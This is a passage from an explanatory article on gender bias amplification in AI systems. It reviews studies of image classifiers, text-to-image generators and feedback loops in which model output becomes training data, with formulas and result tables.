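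Most of the amplification first reported for COCO therefore came from the model predicting "man" too often overall. Men appeared more often than women with 86.6% of the objects, so the extra "man" predictions raised the scores for most objects. The surplus was 4.4 percentage points, close to the 4 points of amplification the formula measured. The original result is poor evidence that the model had strengthened particular stereotypes, such as a link between men and keyboards.

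The surplus was still an error that affected people, because the model mistook women for men more often than men for women. The re-analysis covered COCO but not the imSitu verbs, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.050 for verbs had the same cause.

Some amplification can also remain after the threshold is right. Wang and Russakovsky trained another network on COCO, matched its threshold in the same way, and measured amplification in each direction. The gender-to-object score was 0.001, with a margin of error of 0.002, so they found no sign that a person's gender amplified bias in the model's object predictions. The object-to-gender score, which measures how objects amplify bias in gender predictions, was 0.027, with a margin of 0.013. A program that describes everyone as a "person" cannot amplify bias in gender predictions, and Wang and Russakovsky suggest asking whether a system needs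 to name gender at all.

### Guessing the majority when the evidence is weak

Amplification can arise because guessing the majority is the most accurate choice when a picture gives no clue. Suppose a model labels the gender of the cooks in 200 pictures, and 67% of the cooks are women. In half the pictures the cook's gender is clear, and in the other half it isn't, perhaps because only the cook's hands are visible. If women are 67% of each half, the model correctly labels 67 of the 100 clear pictures "woman". It also labels all 100 unclear pictures "woman", because that is the more likely answer for each. In total, it labels 83.5% of the cooks as women.

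This is an illustration, and it is not how Zhao and colleagues explained their result. The total comes close to their 84% only because the example assumes that half the pictures are unclear. In general:

amplification = share of pictures with no clue × (1 − majority's share)

A model could avoid amplifying the imbalance by guessing "woman" for a random 67% of the unclear pictures. It would then label about 56% of them correctly (0.67² + 0.33²), compared with 67% if it always guessed "woman". A developer who judges the model by accuracy will therefore prefer the version that amplifies the imbalance. Language models also amplify imbalance when they always choose the most likely word.

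According to this formula, amplification should shrink as the majority grows, but the 2017 results showed the opposite. This may be because real clues vary in strength. Suppose a cook has short hair, and short hair is three times as common among the men in the pictures as among the women. If women are 67% of the cooks, the odds start at 2 to 1 in favour of a woman and the hair changes them to 2 to 3, so the model predicts "man". If women are 80% of the cooks, the odds start at 4 to 1 and become 4 to 3, so it predicts "woman". In a more lopsided activity, the model needs stronger evidence to predict the minority gender, and fewer pictures provide it.

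Better evidence reduces this kind of amplification. A model that always gets the right answer has an amplification score of zero, no matter how skewed the data is.

### Experiments with a controlled skew

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) built datasets in which they could set the strength of the skew. They inverted the colours of some pictures, like a photographic negative, and used inverted and normal pictures as the two groups, in place of women and men. The model had to sort the pictures into two classes, each made up of a random half of the dataset's categories. In one setting, 20% of the pictures in the first class and 80% of those in the second were inverted, so inversion helped to predict the class but did not determine it. The researchers measured amplification with the gender-to-task formula, replacing gender with inversion.

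When inversion was unrelated to the class, there was no skew to amplify. When the two were partly linked, the models consistently amplified the skew, usually by more as the skew grew. When inversion matched the class perfectly, amplification fell back to zero on simple pictures of clothing, because the link could not get any stronger. On a harder set of pictures, amplification fell below zero, probably because the model sometimes failed to detect that a picture was inverted.

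Hall and colleagues varied the number of layers in the model from 8 to 110, and also varied the width of the layers and the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps a model simple. In all three experiments, amplification was lowest at a middle setting. They suggest that a small model relies on the easiest clue, which was inversion, while a large one can learn both clues and use inversion to become more confident. The penalty that produced the least amplification was nearly three times as strong as the one that produced the best accuracy, so a developer may have to accept slightly lower accuracy to reduce amplification.

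Varying the amount of training data produced the reverse pattern, with amplification highest at intermediate amounts. The model learned to recognise the classes themselves when it had plenty of data. When it had very little, it probably memorised chance details of the sample instead of learning the general skew.

Training time had one of the clearest effects on amplification. Hall and colleagues trained models for 500 epochs, or passes through the training data. Early on, the models were already accurate on pictures that fitted the skew but did very badly on those that went against it. As the models learned to recognise the classes, accuracy on the second group rose slowly and amplification fell, before rising again slightly near the end.

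The researchers suspected that the models amplified the skew early in training because inversion was easier to spot than the class. To test this, they swapped the two, so that the model had to say whether a picture was inverted, and the object in the picture served as the group. The models then reduced the skew early in training. The researchers also blended a picture showing the class with one showing the group, and varied how visible each was. The models reduced the skew when the group was hard to see. Amplification began to rise once the group picture was more visible than the class picture, and the models went on to increase the skew as the class picture faded further.

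An experiment on real photographs supports the same conclusion. Wang and Russakovsky covered the people in COCO pictures, which made gender hard to see but left most of the surroundings visible. The gender-to-object score fell from 0.001 to −0.005, while the object-to-gender score rose from 0.027 to 0.049 because the model relied more on the objects to guess gender.

Hall and colleagues recommend considering amplification as well as accuracy when choosing a model's size, regularisation and training time. To do this, developers need to know which group each person in their test data belongs to. The experiments used artificial groups and models that sorted pictures into two classes, so they show what can cause amplification but not how much to expect in a hiring or medical model.

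### Why training learns the majority first

Hall and colleagues' models learned the common combinations of group and class before the rare ones. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, NeurIPS, 2025) gives a mathematical reason. Training lowers an average error in which the larger group has more influence. When the minority is small, almost every step that reduces the average error also reduces the majority's error. Bachoc and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this fails only in small regions around the solutions that suit the majority alone, which they call stereotypical predictors. Near each one is a solution that takes account of everyone, which they call a representative predictor.

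They illustrate this with a model that has a single weight, x:

total error = x²/2 + 0.01 × (x − c)²/2

The first term is the majority's error, which is lowest when x is 0, and the second is the minority's, which is lowest when x is c. The total is lowest at about 0.0099c. If training starts at −2c and each step is 0.01 times the slope, x takes about 525 steps to reach 0, the best value for the majority alone. Closing 90% of the remaining gap takes roughly 230 more. Even the final value reduces the minority's error only slightly compared with 0, because both groups share a single weight, like the shared cut-off in the blood-marker example. A large network has enough weights to fit both groups, so continued training can reduce the minority's error substantially.

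The two solutions can be very close in a real network too. In a test with two kinds of image, one of which made up 3% of the data, the weights of the two solutions differed by 0.6% of their overall size. Training still took an average of 469 epochs to get from one to the other.

Bachoc and colleagues also measured the delay in a model trained on census records to predict high income. High-income women were 3% of the training set. The model took 416% longer to reach 90% accuracy for these women than to reach 90% overall. If overall accuracy reached 90% after 10 epochs, accuracy for high-income women would reach it after about 52. A developer who stopped training at epoch 10 would have a model with 90% overall accuracy that still misclassified many high-income women.

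Such a model would probably predict a wider income gap than the data contains, but the study measured the delay, not the skew of the predictions. The result also does not isolate gender, because the comparison group combined high-income men with everyone on a lower income. Some of the delay may therefore reflect the difficulty of recognising high earners of either sex.

Larger models had shorter delays. When Bachoc and colleagues cut one of ten image classes to 1% of its normal size, the extra training time ranged from 450% for a network with about half a million weights to 145% for one with 42 million. There was no delay when the class kept 80% of its images. They recommend larger networks and longer training, but warn that very large models may learn misleading associations.

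### A theory about error gaps

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, use the word for something else. They compare one model trained on both groups with two models trained on one group each:

amplification = error gap between the groups in the shared model / error gap between the separate models

Suppose separate models for men and women have errors of 4 and 6, a gap of 2. If a shared model has errors of 5 and 11, the gap is 6 and the amplification is 6/2, or 3. Any value above 1 means that sharing a model widened the gap. The measure doesn't capture whether the model links women with cooking, so a model could amplify bias by this measure while reducing it by Wang and Russakovsky's.

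Subramonian and colleagues derived formulas for these errors in a simple model that adds up weighted features, with an adjustable number of weights. Like Sarao Mannelli and colleagues in their earlier work on scarcity, they assumed a very large dataset with very many features. The formulas, which closely matched their simulations, show that amplification can occur even if the two groups are the same size, because the groups can differ in how features relate to outcomes, how much the features vary and how noisy the labels are.

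One set of simulations used three features for every four training examples. Models with more weights than examples generally amplified the gap, and longer training made this worse. Models with fewer weights than examples generally reduced the gap, especially with longer training. When the numbers of weights and examples were close, the gap shrank and then grew during training, so it was smallest if training stopped at the point where it began to grow.

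This seems to contradict the advice from Bachoc and colleagues to use bigger models and train them longer, but the studies measured different things. Bachoc and colleagues also studied a small minority that models learn late in training, while these simulations had two groups of equal size. Longer training can therefore help or harm, so a developer has to check the results for each gender as training proceeds.

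Subramonian and colleagues also found a case where sharing a model between groups helped. They coloured handwritten digits red or green at random and gave 5% of the red training digits and 25% of the green ones the wrong label. When each colour had its own model, the green model did much worse than the red one. A shared network was about equally accurate on both colours, because it could apply what it learned from the cleaner red examples to the green ones. The wrong labels were random. If they had all pushed green digits towards the same answer, as assessors' ratings can do with women, the shared network could have learned the error.

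### Models that copy or reduce the skew

Several studies have found no amplification, or the reverse, although the answer can depend on the formula. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, trained nine image models on 24,301 imSitu pictures and applied several measures to the same predictions. Two of these measures train a second program to make guesses. Leakage amplification checks whether it can guess a person's gender better from the model's answers than from the true activity labels. DPA, their own measure, checks whether knowing a person's gender helps it guess the model's answers more than it helps with the true labels:

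DPA = (success with the model's answers − success with the true labels) / sum of the two

| Measure | Models that amplified the skew | Models that reduced it |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 formula | 7 | 2 |
| Directional, gender to activity | 0 | 9 |
| Leakage amplification | 9 | 0 |
| DPA, gender to activity | 4 | 5 |

The directional scores ranged from −0.0005 to −0.0017. For comparison, the average chance that a picture shows any particular one of the 205 activities is about 0.005. Tokas and colleagues prefer DPA because it ranked the models in nearly the same order as a separate test of how much gender influenced them. That agreement supports the ranking, but it doesn't show which models fall above zero and which below.

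A score of zero can also mean that a formula has failed to detect amplification. When Tokas and colleagues used equal numbers of women and men for every activity, the 2017 formula and the directional one gave exactly zero for all nine models, but DPA was positive for each. Even with equal numbers, the images can contain unlabelled clues to gender. If most of the women cooking wear hairnets and most of the men do not, a model can still link hairnets, cooking and women.

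DPA has a weakness too. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and an employer hires 50 of the men and 25 of the women. By the directional measure, this record is unbiased because the hiring rates are equal, but by DPA it is biased because the numbers in each category differ. DPA may therefore understate how much bias a model adds. Tokas and colleagues recommend the directional measure for such cases.

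An image-captioning model can reduce a skew in one direction and amplify it in the other. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (Nair, Tokas and Kerner, 2025) compared captions from 13 models with captions people had written for the same COCO pictures. Its measure takes account of the whole sentence and runs from −1 to 1, with negative scores for reduced skew and positive scores for amplified skew. For the effect of gender on objects, all 13 models scored below zero, from −0.09 to −0.76. This may be partly because the score also falls if a model mentions the objects less often than people do. For the effect of objects on gender, eight models scored above zero. All eight were among the ten trained on COCO captions, so the human captions are a true training baseline for them.

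One of the 13 was an older captioning model with a correction called Equalizer, designed to make it use gendered words more carefully. The correction lowered the object-to-gender score slightly, from 0.27 to 0.26. It also moved the gender-to-object score from −0.44 to −0.09, so the model lost most of its advantage over the human captions in that direction. With only the object-to-gender score measured, the correction would have looked like a small improvement.

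Zero amplification does not make a model fair if the training data is unfair. In the earlier example of label bias, assessors wrongly rejected one in five suitable women, and a model that copied their decisions exactly would show zero amplification. Hall and colleagues make the same point about any data in which one group gets the better outcome more often.

For tasks with no right answer, such as filling in the pronoun in a sentence about a worker, researchers also have to choose a baseline for measuring amplification. Wang and Russakovsky scored one language model's pronoun choices against three baselines. The same choices scored 0.14 against equal use of "he" and "she", 0.04 against Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training data, and −0.13 against US workforce figures.

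## Image generators and the question of what they amplify

If an image generator is given the prompt "a photo of an accountant", a picture of a woman is as correct as a picture of a man. Researchers can count the women and men in a large batch of pictures, but whether the result counts as amplification depends on the baseline they compare it with.

### How a prompt becomes a person

Stable Diffusion and FLUX.2, two widely studied generators, are diffusion models. During training, the developers add random noise to a picture, and the model learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each step, often about 30 times, until a clear image is left. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that influence every step.

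If the prompt doesn't state a gender, the random starting noise helps determine which one appears, so five hundred runs with different noise give a mix of women and men. A model that had learned its data perfectly would produce the same mix as the training pictures with the same caption. That mix may differ a lot from the mix across all training pictures that show the same job.

### One occupation, three baselines

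For *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 500 pictures of accountants for each of four prompts. They also sampled 500 training pictures whose captions mentioned an accountant, and 29.8% of these showed women. Women made up 59.1% of US accountants in 2025, according to official figures listed in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

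| Baseline | Women in baseline | "A photo of the face of an accountant": 29.5% women | "A portrait photo of an accountant": 3.4% women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 29.8% | Replicates the skew | Amplifies it, with 26.4 points fewer women |
| US workforce | 59.1% | 29.6 points fewer women | 55.7 points fewer women |
| Parity | 50% | 20.5 points fewer women | 46.6 points fewer women |

Pictures from the first prompt match the gender balance of the training data almost exactly, but the share of women in them is still half that in the workforce. The model has reversed the workforce's skew rather than amplified it, because most US accountants are women and most of the pictures show men. A third prompt, for an accountant "smiling", gave 43.8% women, closer to parity than the training pictures.

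Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) warn in *How I Met Your Bias* that researchers sometimes report amplification after comparing a model only with real-world statistics. If the model has only copied the skew in its data, developers need to change the data, but if it has added to that skew, they also need to look at how it was trained and how it generates pictures.

### How much of the 12.57 points remained

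Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison for 62 occupations, using a version of the 2017 formula for classifiers:

amplification = |women's share of generated pictures − 50| − |women's share of training pictures − 50|

For the portraits of accountants, this gives 46.6 − 20.2 = 26.4 points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points, but it leaves out cases where the majority changed from one gender to the other, which include some of the largest errors. Supervisors, for example, were 65.2% women in the training pictures but at most 18.3% in the generated ones.

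Most of the apparent amplification came from comparing short prompts that never stated a gender with training captions that often did. In 59.5% of the training captions, a name, a pronoun or a word such as "female" gave the gender. People tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. For example, captions gave the gender for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones.

Women were 17.6% of the mechanics in the training pictures. The captions didn't state a gender for 32% of the women and 70% of the men. Out of 1,000 pictures of mechanics, that would be about 56 women and 577 men, so women would be only about 9% of the pictures without a stated gender. That is the fairer baseline for a prompt that doesn't mention gender. A model that matched it would appear to have halved the share of women if researchers compared its output with all the training pictures of mechanics.

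Captions and prompts can also use the same word for different people. Some training captions with the word "president" described heads of companies and associations, while the prompts mostly produced pictures of national leaders. Seshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model to find the 500 captions for each job most similar in wording to the prompt. Finally, they used training captions as prompts and generated ten pictures from each.

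| Training pictures used as the baseline | Prompts | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption that mentions the job | Four short prompts | 12.57 |
| Captions without a stated gender | Four short prompts | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | Four short prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without a stated gender | Four short prompts | 4.35 |
| Any caption that mentions the job | The same captions | 0.68 |
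| Captions without a stated gender | The same captions | 2.05 |

About a third of the original figure remained after both corrections to the baseline, and 5% remained when the prompts and captions were identical. The 0.68 partly reflects how closely the model follows captions, because it produced the stated gender 98.4% of the time when the caption gave one. The 2.05 is better evidence that the model had learned roughly the right gender mix, although details such as a beard could still reveal the gender. Both figures were significantly above zero.

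The amplification that remained after both corrections also depended on the prompt. It was 1.11 points for prompts beginning "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for those beginning "A portrait photo of". Seshadri and colleagues could not explain the difference. They labelled gender with the image-matching model CLIP and kept only pictures labelled with at least 90% confidence. CLIP's labels matched the majority view of seven people for 98% of 200 pictures.

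These results suggest that Stable Diffusion mostly copied its data, which fits the strong link that Girrbach and colleagues found between web images and the gender skew in 742,000 generated pictures. Someone who types a short prompt still gets skewed output. For three of the four prompts, women made up between 0% and 1.6% of the mechanics.

### Guidance strength

Some of the skew arises when the program generates the picture. At each step, most diffusion models make one noise prediction with the prompt and another with an empty prompt. A setting called the guidance scale, w, then exaggerates the difference:

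prediction used = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

At w = 1, the program simply uses the prediction it made with the prompt. Higher values make pictures fit the prompt more closely but vary less. The default is 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for FLUX.2.

A simplified case shows what this can do to gender. If gender were the only thing that differed between the pictures, guidance would change the odds of drawing a woman as follows:

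odds with guidance = odds without prompt × (odds with prompt / odds without prompt)^w

Suppose an empty prompt produces equal numbers of women and men, and w is 3. The share of women would fall from 30% to 7% in one job and rise from 70% to 93% in another. If an empty prompt instead produced 60% women, the first share would fall to 3% and the second would rise only to 85%. Guidance exaggerates how far each job departs from the empty-prompt share, so a model that produces mostly women from an empty prompt can produce more men for a given job than one that starts from equal numbers.

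Kim and colleagues tested guidance on coloured digits, in which the digits stood for jobs and the colours, red or green, stood for gender. Red made up between 20% and 80% of the training examples, depending on the digit. With guidance off, the model's output stayed within about 2 percentage points of those shares. As guidance rose, each digit's more common colour became more dominant, and about two thirds of the change came between the two lowest settings.

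The researchers then tested 25 occupations with four prompts each, comparing images made at a low and a high guidance scale. They used workforce figures to determine the majority gender in each job.

| Effect of raising guidance | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-male jobs: cases in which men's share rose | 75.0% | 96.2% |
| Average rise in those cases | 8.4 points | 18.2 points |
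| Majority-female jobs: cases in which women's share rose | 70.8% | 39.6% |
| Average rise in those cases | 5.2 points | 13.1 points |

The simplified case predicts this imbalance if both models lean towards women without a prompt. The results suggest that they do, because guidance left the gender mix unchanged when women were about 61% of the pictures in Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% in FLUX.2, rather than 50%. When Kim and colleagues shifted the empty prompt towards "male", these thresholds fell to 52% and 50%, and the imbalance shrank. The developers have not published the training data, so the source of the lean is unknown, and the tests can show how guidance changes a model's output but not how far that output departs from the training data.

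Guidance accounts for only part of the distance from an even gender split. At the worst guidance setting for each job, FLUX.2's pictures were on average 44.3 points from an even split. Adjusting the empty prompt for each job reduced this to 36.0 points.

### The sampler

The settings of the sampler, the procedure that removes the noise, can change the gender mix without any retraining. Roos and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of steps from 6 to 250. As the number of steps increased, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, and the share of women fell from about one in 20 to one in 77. The skew kept growing well after picture quality had stopped improving.

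The change is small compared with the effect of prompt wording. In Seshadri and colleagues' tests of the older Stable Diffusion 1.4, women were 8.0% of lawyers in portraits but 47.7% of lawyers "at work". Roos and colleagues did not estimate women's share of the lawyers in the training data, so the lawyer test cannot show whether any setting amplified an imbalance in that data.

Roos and colleagues could compare the skew in generated pictures with the skew in the training data by using smaller models trained on datasets whose skew they knew. In one dataset of faces, nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. The same trained model could produce pictures that were less skewed or more skewed than its data, depending on the guidance scale and the number of steps. The researchers suspect that taking few steps introduces early errors that push some pictures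 away from the most common combinations, but they did not test this directly.

### Thirteen commercial models

*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) compared commercial generators in July and August 2025. Each model received 75 prompts, 25 each for stereotypically male jobs, stereotypically female jobs and jobs with no strong stereotype. The table shows the percentage of pictures with men for six of the models. The last column shows how much further each model was from parity than the US workforce, averaged across the two stereotyped groups. A negative figure means the model was closer to parity than the workforce.

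| | Male-typed jobs | Female-typed jobs | Other jobs | All pictures | Change in skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 81.1% | 17.0% | 49.8% | – | – |
| Runway Gen-4 | 96% | 4% | 40% | 46.7% | +44% |
| GPT Image 1 | 96% | 16% | 88% | 66.7% | +26% |
| Imagen 4 | 96% | 16% | 44% | 52.0% | +26% |
| Recraft V3 | 100% | 24% | 96% | 73.3% | +20% |
| Amazon Titan v2 | 75% | 20% | 60% | 48.5% | −14% |
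| Amazon Nova Canvas | 64% | 37.5% | 44% | 48.6% | −59% |
| All 13 models | 93.0% | 22.5% | 68.3% | 61.0% | – |

Gen-4 was the most stereotyped model in the test, even though it depicted close to equal numbers of women and men overall. The totals were close because its surplus of men in some jobs cancelled out its surplus of women in others. Nova Canvas had almost the same overall share of men but a much smaller difference between the two kinds of job. An audit based only on the totals would have rated the two models about equally fair.

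Across all the models, images of male-typed jobs showed 12 percentage points more men than the workforce has. Images of female-typed jobs also showed more men, by about 5.5 points, although Contreras describes this result as 5.6 points fewer. This difference was not statistically significant. For jobs with no strong stereotype, the models showed 18.5 points more men, so they combined a stereotype with a general default to men.

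Each model produced only one picture per prompt, or about 25 in each group, so small differences between models mean little. Titan refused nine of the prompts for male-typed jobs, so its 75% is based on the other 16. Contreras works for Aymara, the company whose software wrote the prompts and judged the pictures. A human rater agreed with the software on 135 of 140 pictures. Language models looked up the workforce figures, which came mostly from official sources.

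### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion. Men appeared in 76.4% of all pictures and in 57.6% of those for ten historically female occupations. Men hold an average of 19% of those ten jobs, so if the models had amplified the stereotypes in the workforce, men would have appeared in less than 19% of those pictures.

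| | Men in historically male jobs | Men in historically female jobs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 80% | 19% | 61 points |
| All four versions | 95% | 58% | 38 points |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 97% | 66% | 31 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 95% | 45% | 50 points |

The models overrepresented men in both groups of jobs, so their overall lean towards men was strong, but the gap between the groups was smaller than in the workforce. The clearest example is social workers, 82% of whom are women in the US, compared with only 22% of those generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1. Across Contreras's 13 models, the gap between male-typed and female-typed jobs was instead wider than in the workforce, at 70.5 points compared with 64.

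The overall share of men rose from 77.0% in version 1.5 to 77.3% in 2.1 and 81.0% in XL, then fell to 70.1% in 3 Medium. Nearly all the improvement in 3 Medium came from showing more women in historically female jobs. Men made up 98% of its pilots, up from 80–88% in earlier versions. A developer aiming to match the workforce would count the overall change as progress, but one trying to weaken stereotypes might not, because the gap between historically male and historically female jobs grew.

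Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a program trained mainly on real photographs, to label each picture as showing a man or a woman. One of them checked 50 pictures and agreed with 48 of the labels. That sample is small, and errors in one direction could account for the 57.6% male majority. If the program had labelled 15% of the women as men and made no errors in the other direction, the true share of men would be about 50%, still far above the 19% in the workforce.

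The choice of jobs matters too. Gupta and Brown counted "cleaner" as historically female, although their own estimate puts women at 46% of cleaners. Men make up about 54% of the pictures for the other nine jobs. All the models ran with a guidance scale of 7.5 and 30 steps, and other settings could give different shares. Because the study compared the pictures only with the workforce and parity, it cannot show whether the default to men came from the training data or from the way the models generate pictures.

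### Newer commercial generators

Midjourney also produced mostly men in a test published in October 2026. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali (2026) asked it for pictures of 67 occupations without stating a gender. Men appeared in 82.1% of the pictures when the prompt named the job, as in "portrait of a doctor", and in 65.7% when it described the work, as in "someone who helps people in hospital". Describing the work instead of naming the job changed the picture from a man to a woman for thirteen jobs and from a woman to a man for two.

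Midjourney produced a woman for 11 of the named jobs. Eight of those jobs had a published US workforce figure, and women were the majority in seven of the eight. But Kamali and colleagues generated only one picture for each combination of job and wording. A single picture of a male engineer could come from a model that draws engineers as men 60% of the time or from one that always does, so the test measures the model's overall default much better than its skew in any one job.

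Different models can default to opposite genders when a prompt mentions no job. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested two generators in January 2026 with four short descriptions of a person, making 400 pictures per prompt with each model. DeepFace again labeled the gender of the people pictured.

| Women in pictures | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 86.5% |
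| "an individual" | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| "someone" | 72.5% | 99.5% |
| All four prompts | 29.4% | 93.7% |

Compared with an even split, GPT Image 1.5 under-represents women and Gemini under-represents men. The companies' training data is not public, so Balestri could not test whether either model amplified an imbalance in it. The results also don't predict how Gemini would draw an engineer, since a model can draw mostly women when prompted for "a person" and mostly men when prompted for a particular job.

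## Model output that returns as training data

A model's skew can outlast the model if its output ends up in the records that train the next one. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, describe this with a program that tags photographs:

1. Developers train a model on pictures that people have tagged.
2. Some users let the model tag their new pictures, while others still tag by hand.
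3. Both groups post their pictures online.
4. Developers collect pictures from the web again and train a new model on the larger set.

If the first model tagged some female doctors as nurses, the second model learns those mistakes as correct labels.

Generated text, images and tags are one route back into the data. Decisions are another, because they can determine whose outcomes anyone observes. A third runs through people, whose own views may shift after they see skewed output and who then write, hire and take pictures accordingly. Researchers have followed gender skew through repeated rounds of training only in the laboratory. In deployed systems, they have found separate parts of each loop:

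| Route | Found in deployed systems | Found only in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Generated material | AI-written text on about a quarter of web pages | Gender skew that changes over several rounds of training |
| Decisions | Loan records without outcomes for rejected applicants; job adverts that reach different mixes of women and men | – |
| People's views | Image searches that show more men in less equal countries | Changes in whom people expect to be hired, or choose themselves |

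### How a small addition builds up

Suppose women are 60% of the people in some role in human-made records, and every model shows 5 percentage points more women than its training data. If each model trains only on the previous model's output, the share rises to 65%, 70%, 75% and so on, and the eighth model shows only women. Now suppose a fraction h of each training set is fresh human data, in which women are still 60%. A model's excess over the human records is then:

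new excess = (1 − h) × previous excess + 5

The excess stops growing when it reaches 5/h.

| Fresh human data | 1st model | 2nd model | 4th model | 8th model | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 70% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 65% | 69% | 74.8% | 80.8% | 85% |
| 50% | 65% | 67.5% | 69.4% | 70.0% | 70% |

Taori and Hashimoto proved a general version of this limit. In each round, people add m new records and the current model adds k. If no model departs from the skew of its training data by more than δ, and δ does not increase as the dataset grows, the total departure from the human records is at most:

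δ × (m + k) / m

They tested the loop on imSitu, the photographs from the 2017 amplification study, using activities in which women were 60 to 80% of the people. Women made up about 70% of the people in the data but 90% in the first model's predictions. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when models labelled four fifths of the new pictures and 95% when they labelled half. For activities that leaned male, the predicted share of men rose. The formula gives no useful limit here, because an initial error of 20 points puts the limit above 100%. Most of the skew was present before any feedback, so fixing the first model would have reduced it more than adding human labels.

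Training on model output adds little bias when the first model's predictions closely match the proportions in its training data. In a similar test with animal and vehicle pictures, half of which showed dogs, the share of "dog" predictions rose by less than 1 percentage point over 90 rounds.

### How much human text is left

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. It was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most connected ones. The study did not examine gender.

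If 76% of a training set were human text, the limit in the example above would be 5/0.76, or 6.6 points, which is little more than the 5 points a single model adds. But the proportion of human text in a training set may differ from that on the web. Developers filter web pages, and *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers now routinely train language models on synthetic data.

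Much of the research on these loops concerns model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output lose quality, and rare words and facts in particular. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse typically appears within a few generations if developers add too little fresh human data. Marchi and colleagues call the exact minimum amount of fresh data an open question and derive new guarantees for it.

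### The fairness-collapse experiments

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether gender bias grows in such a loop, and whether it grows before quality falls. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model with half a billion weights, and 27,752 human-written biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset, with equal numbers for each of 28 professions.

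The model first trained on human-written biographies. In each later round, it wrote a new set and trained on that. In the "seeded" runs, it received the first 30 tokens of a real biography and wrote the rest, so nearly half of the text was still human-written. In the "few-shot" runs, it received three real biographies as examples and wrote an entire new one.

To measure bias, Proskurina and colleagues showed the model real biographies from outside the training set. For each one, it had to choose between the right profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. They calculated the true positive rate gap between men and women in each profession and combined the 28 gaps:

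overall gap = square root of the average squared gap

Squaring removes the direction, so the figure shows how unequal the results are but not which gender is worse off. Squaring also gives large gaps extra weight.

The table compares these runs with a control in which the model kept training on the same human biographies. MMLU is a general-knowledge test with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

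| Rounds after the first training | Gap: seeded | Gap: few-shot | Gap: human text only | MMLU: seeded | MMLU: few-shot | MMLU: human text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 12.6 | 42.0 | 40.6 | 40.3 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 11.3 | 39.5 | 38.8 | 38.2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 12.4 | 35.5 | 29.2 | 36.3 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 12.6 | 33.8 | 26.9 | 34.6 |
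| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | – | 32.1 | 24.6 | – |

In the control, extra training on human text did not widen the gap, which is the best evidence that the synthetic text did. Some existing gaps grew very large in the seeded runs. The gap favouring male attorneys rose from 20.5 to 49.0 points, and the gap favouring female nurses rose from 8.8 to 42.8.

The changes from round to round are less certain. The table has a single figure for each round, with no margin of error, and the gaps for some professions changed sharply between rounds. For physicians, the gap went from 5 points in the third round to 44 in the fourth and 12 in the fifth. If physicians and interior designers had kept their third-round gaps, the fourth-round peak would have been 17.3 instead of 20.4.

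Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before quality falls. The first seeded round fits this, because the gap widened by 2.7 points while MMLU barely moved. But over the next two rounds the gap stayed about the same while MMLU fell by more than 6 points, and only then did the gap jump to 20.4. In the few-shot runs, the gap narrowed as MMLU fell to the level of guessing. The model's accuracy at recognising professions also fell, from 79% in the second round to 72% in the fifth, so the narrower gap doesn't show that the model became fairer while still working well.

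They also point out that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, kept improving. But they measured it on each round's own training text, which was mostly or partly the model's writing. A model can get better at predicting its own increasingly uniform text while getting worse at everything else. MMLU scores fell almost as far in the human-only control as in the seeded runs, so much of that fall probably came from repeated training on biographies, whoever wrote them.

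A second version of the experiment supports their claim better. The researchers still used each model to write the next set of biographies, but started every round of training from the same earlier model. After five rounds, the gap was 17.9 in the seeded runs and 18.9 in the few-shot runs, while MMLU scores had dropped by only 3 and 5 points, respectively.

Two other bias tests gave conflicting results for the original seeded runs. The SoFA score doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. On CrowS-Pairs, the model gave the stereotyped sentence a higher probability in 57.8% of pairs at the start, 61.3% after one round and 55.6% after five. Proskurina and colleagues warn that larger models may behave differently.

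### Loops that settle or shrink

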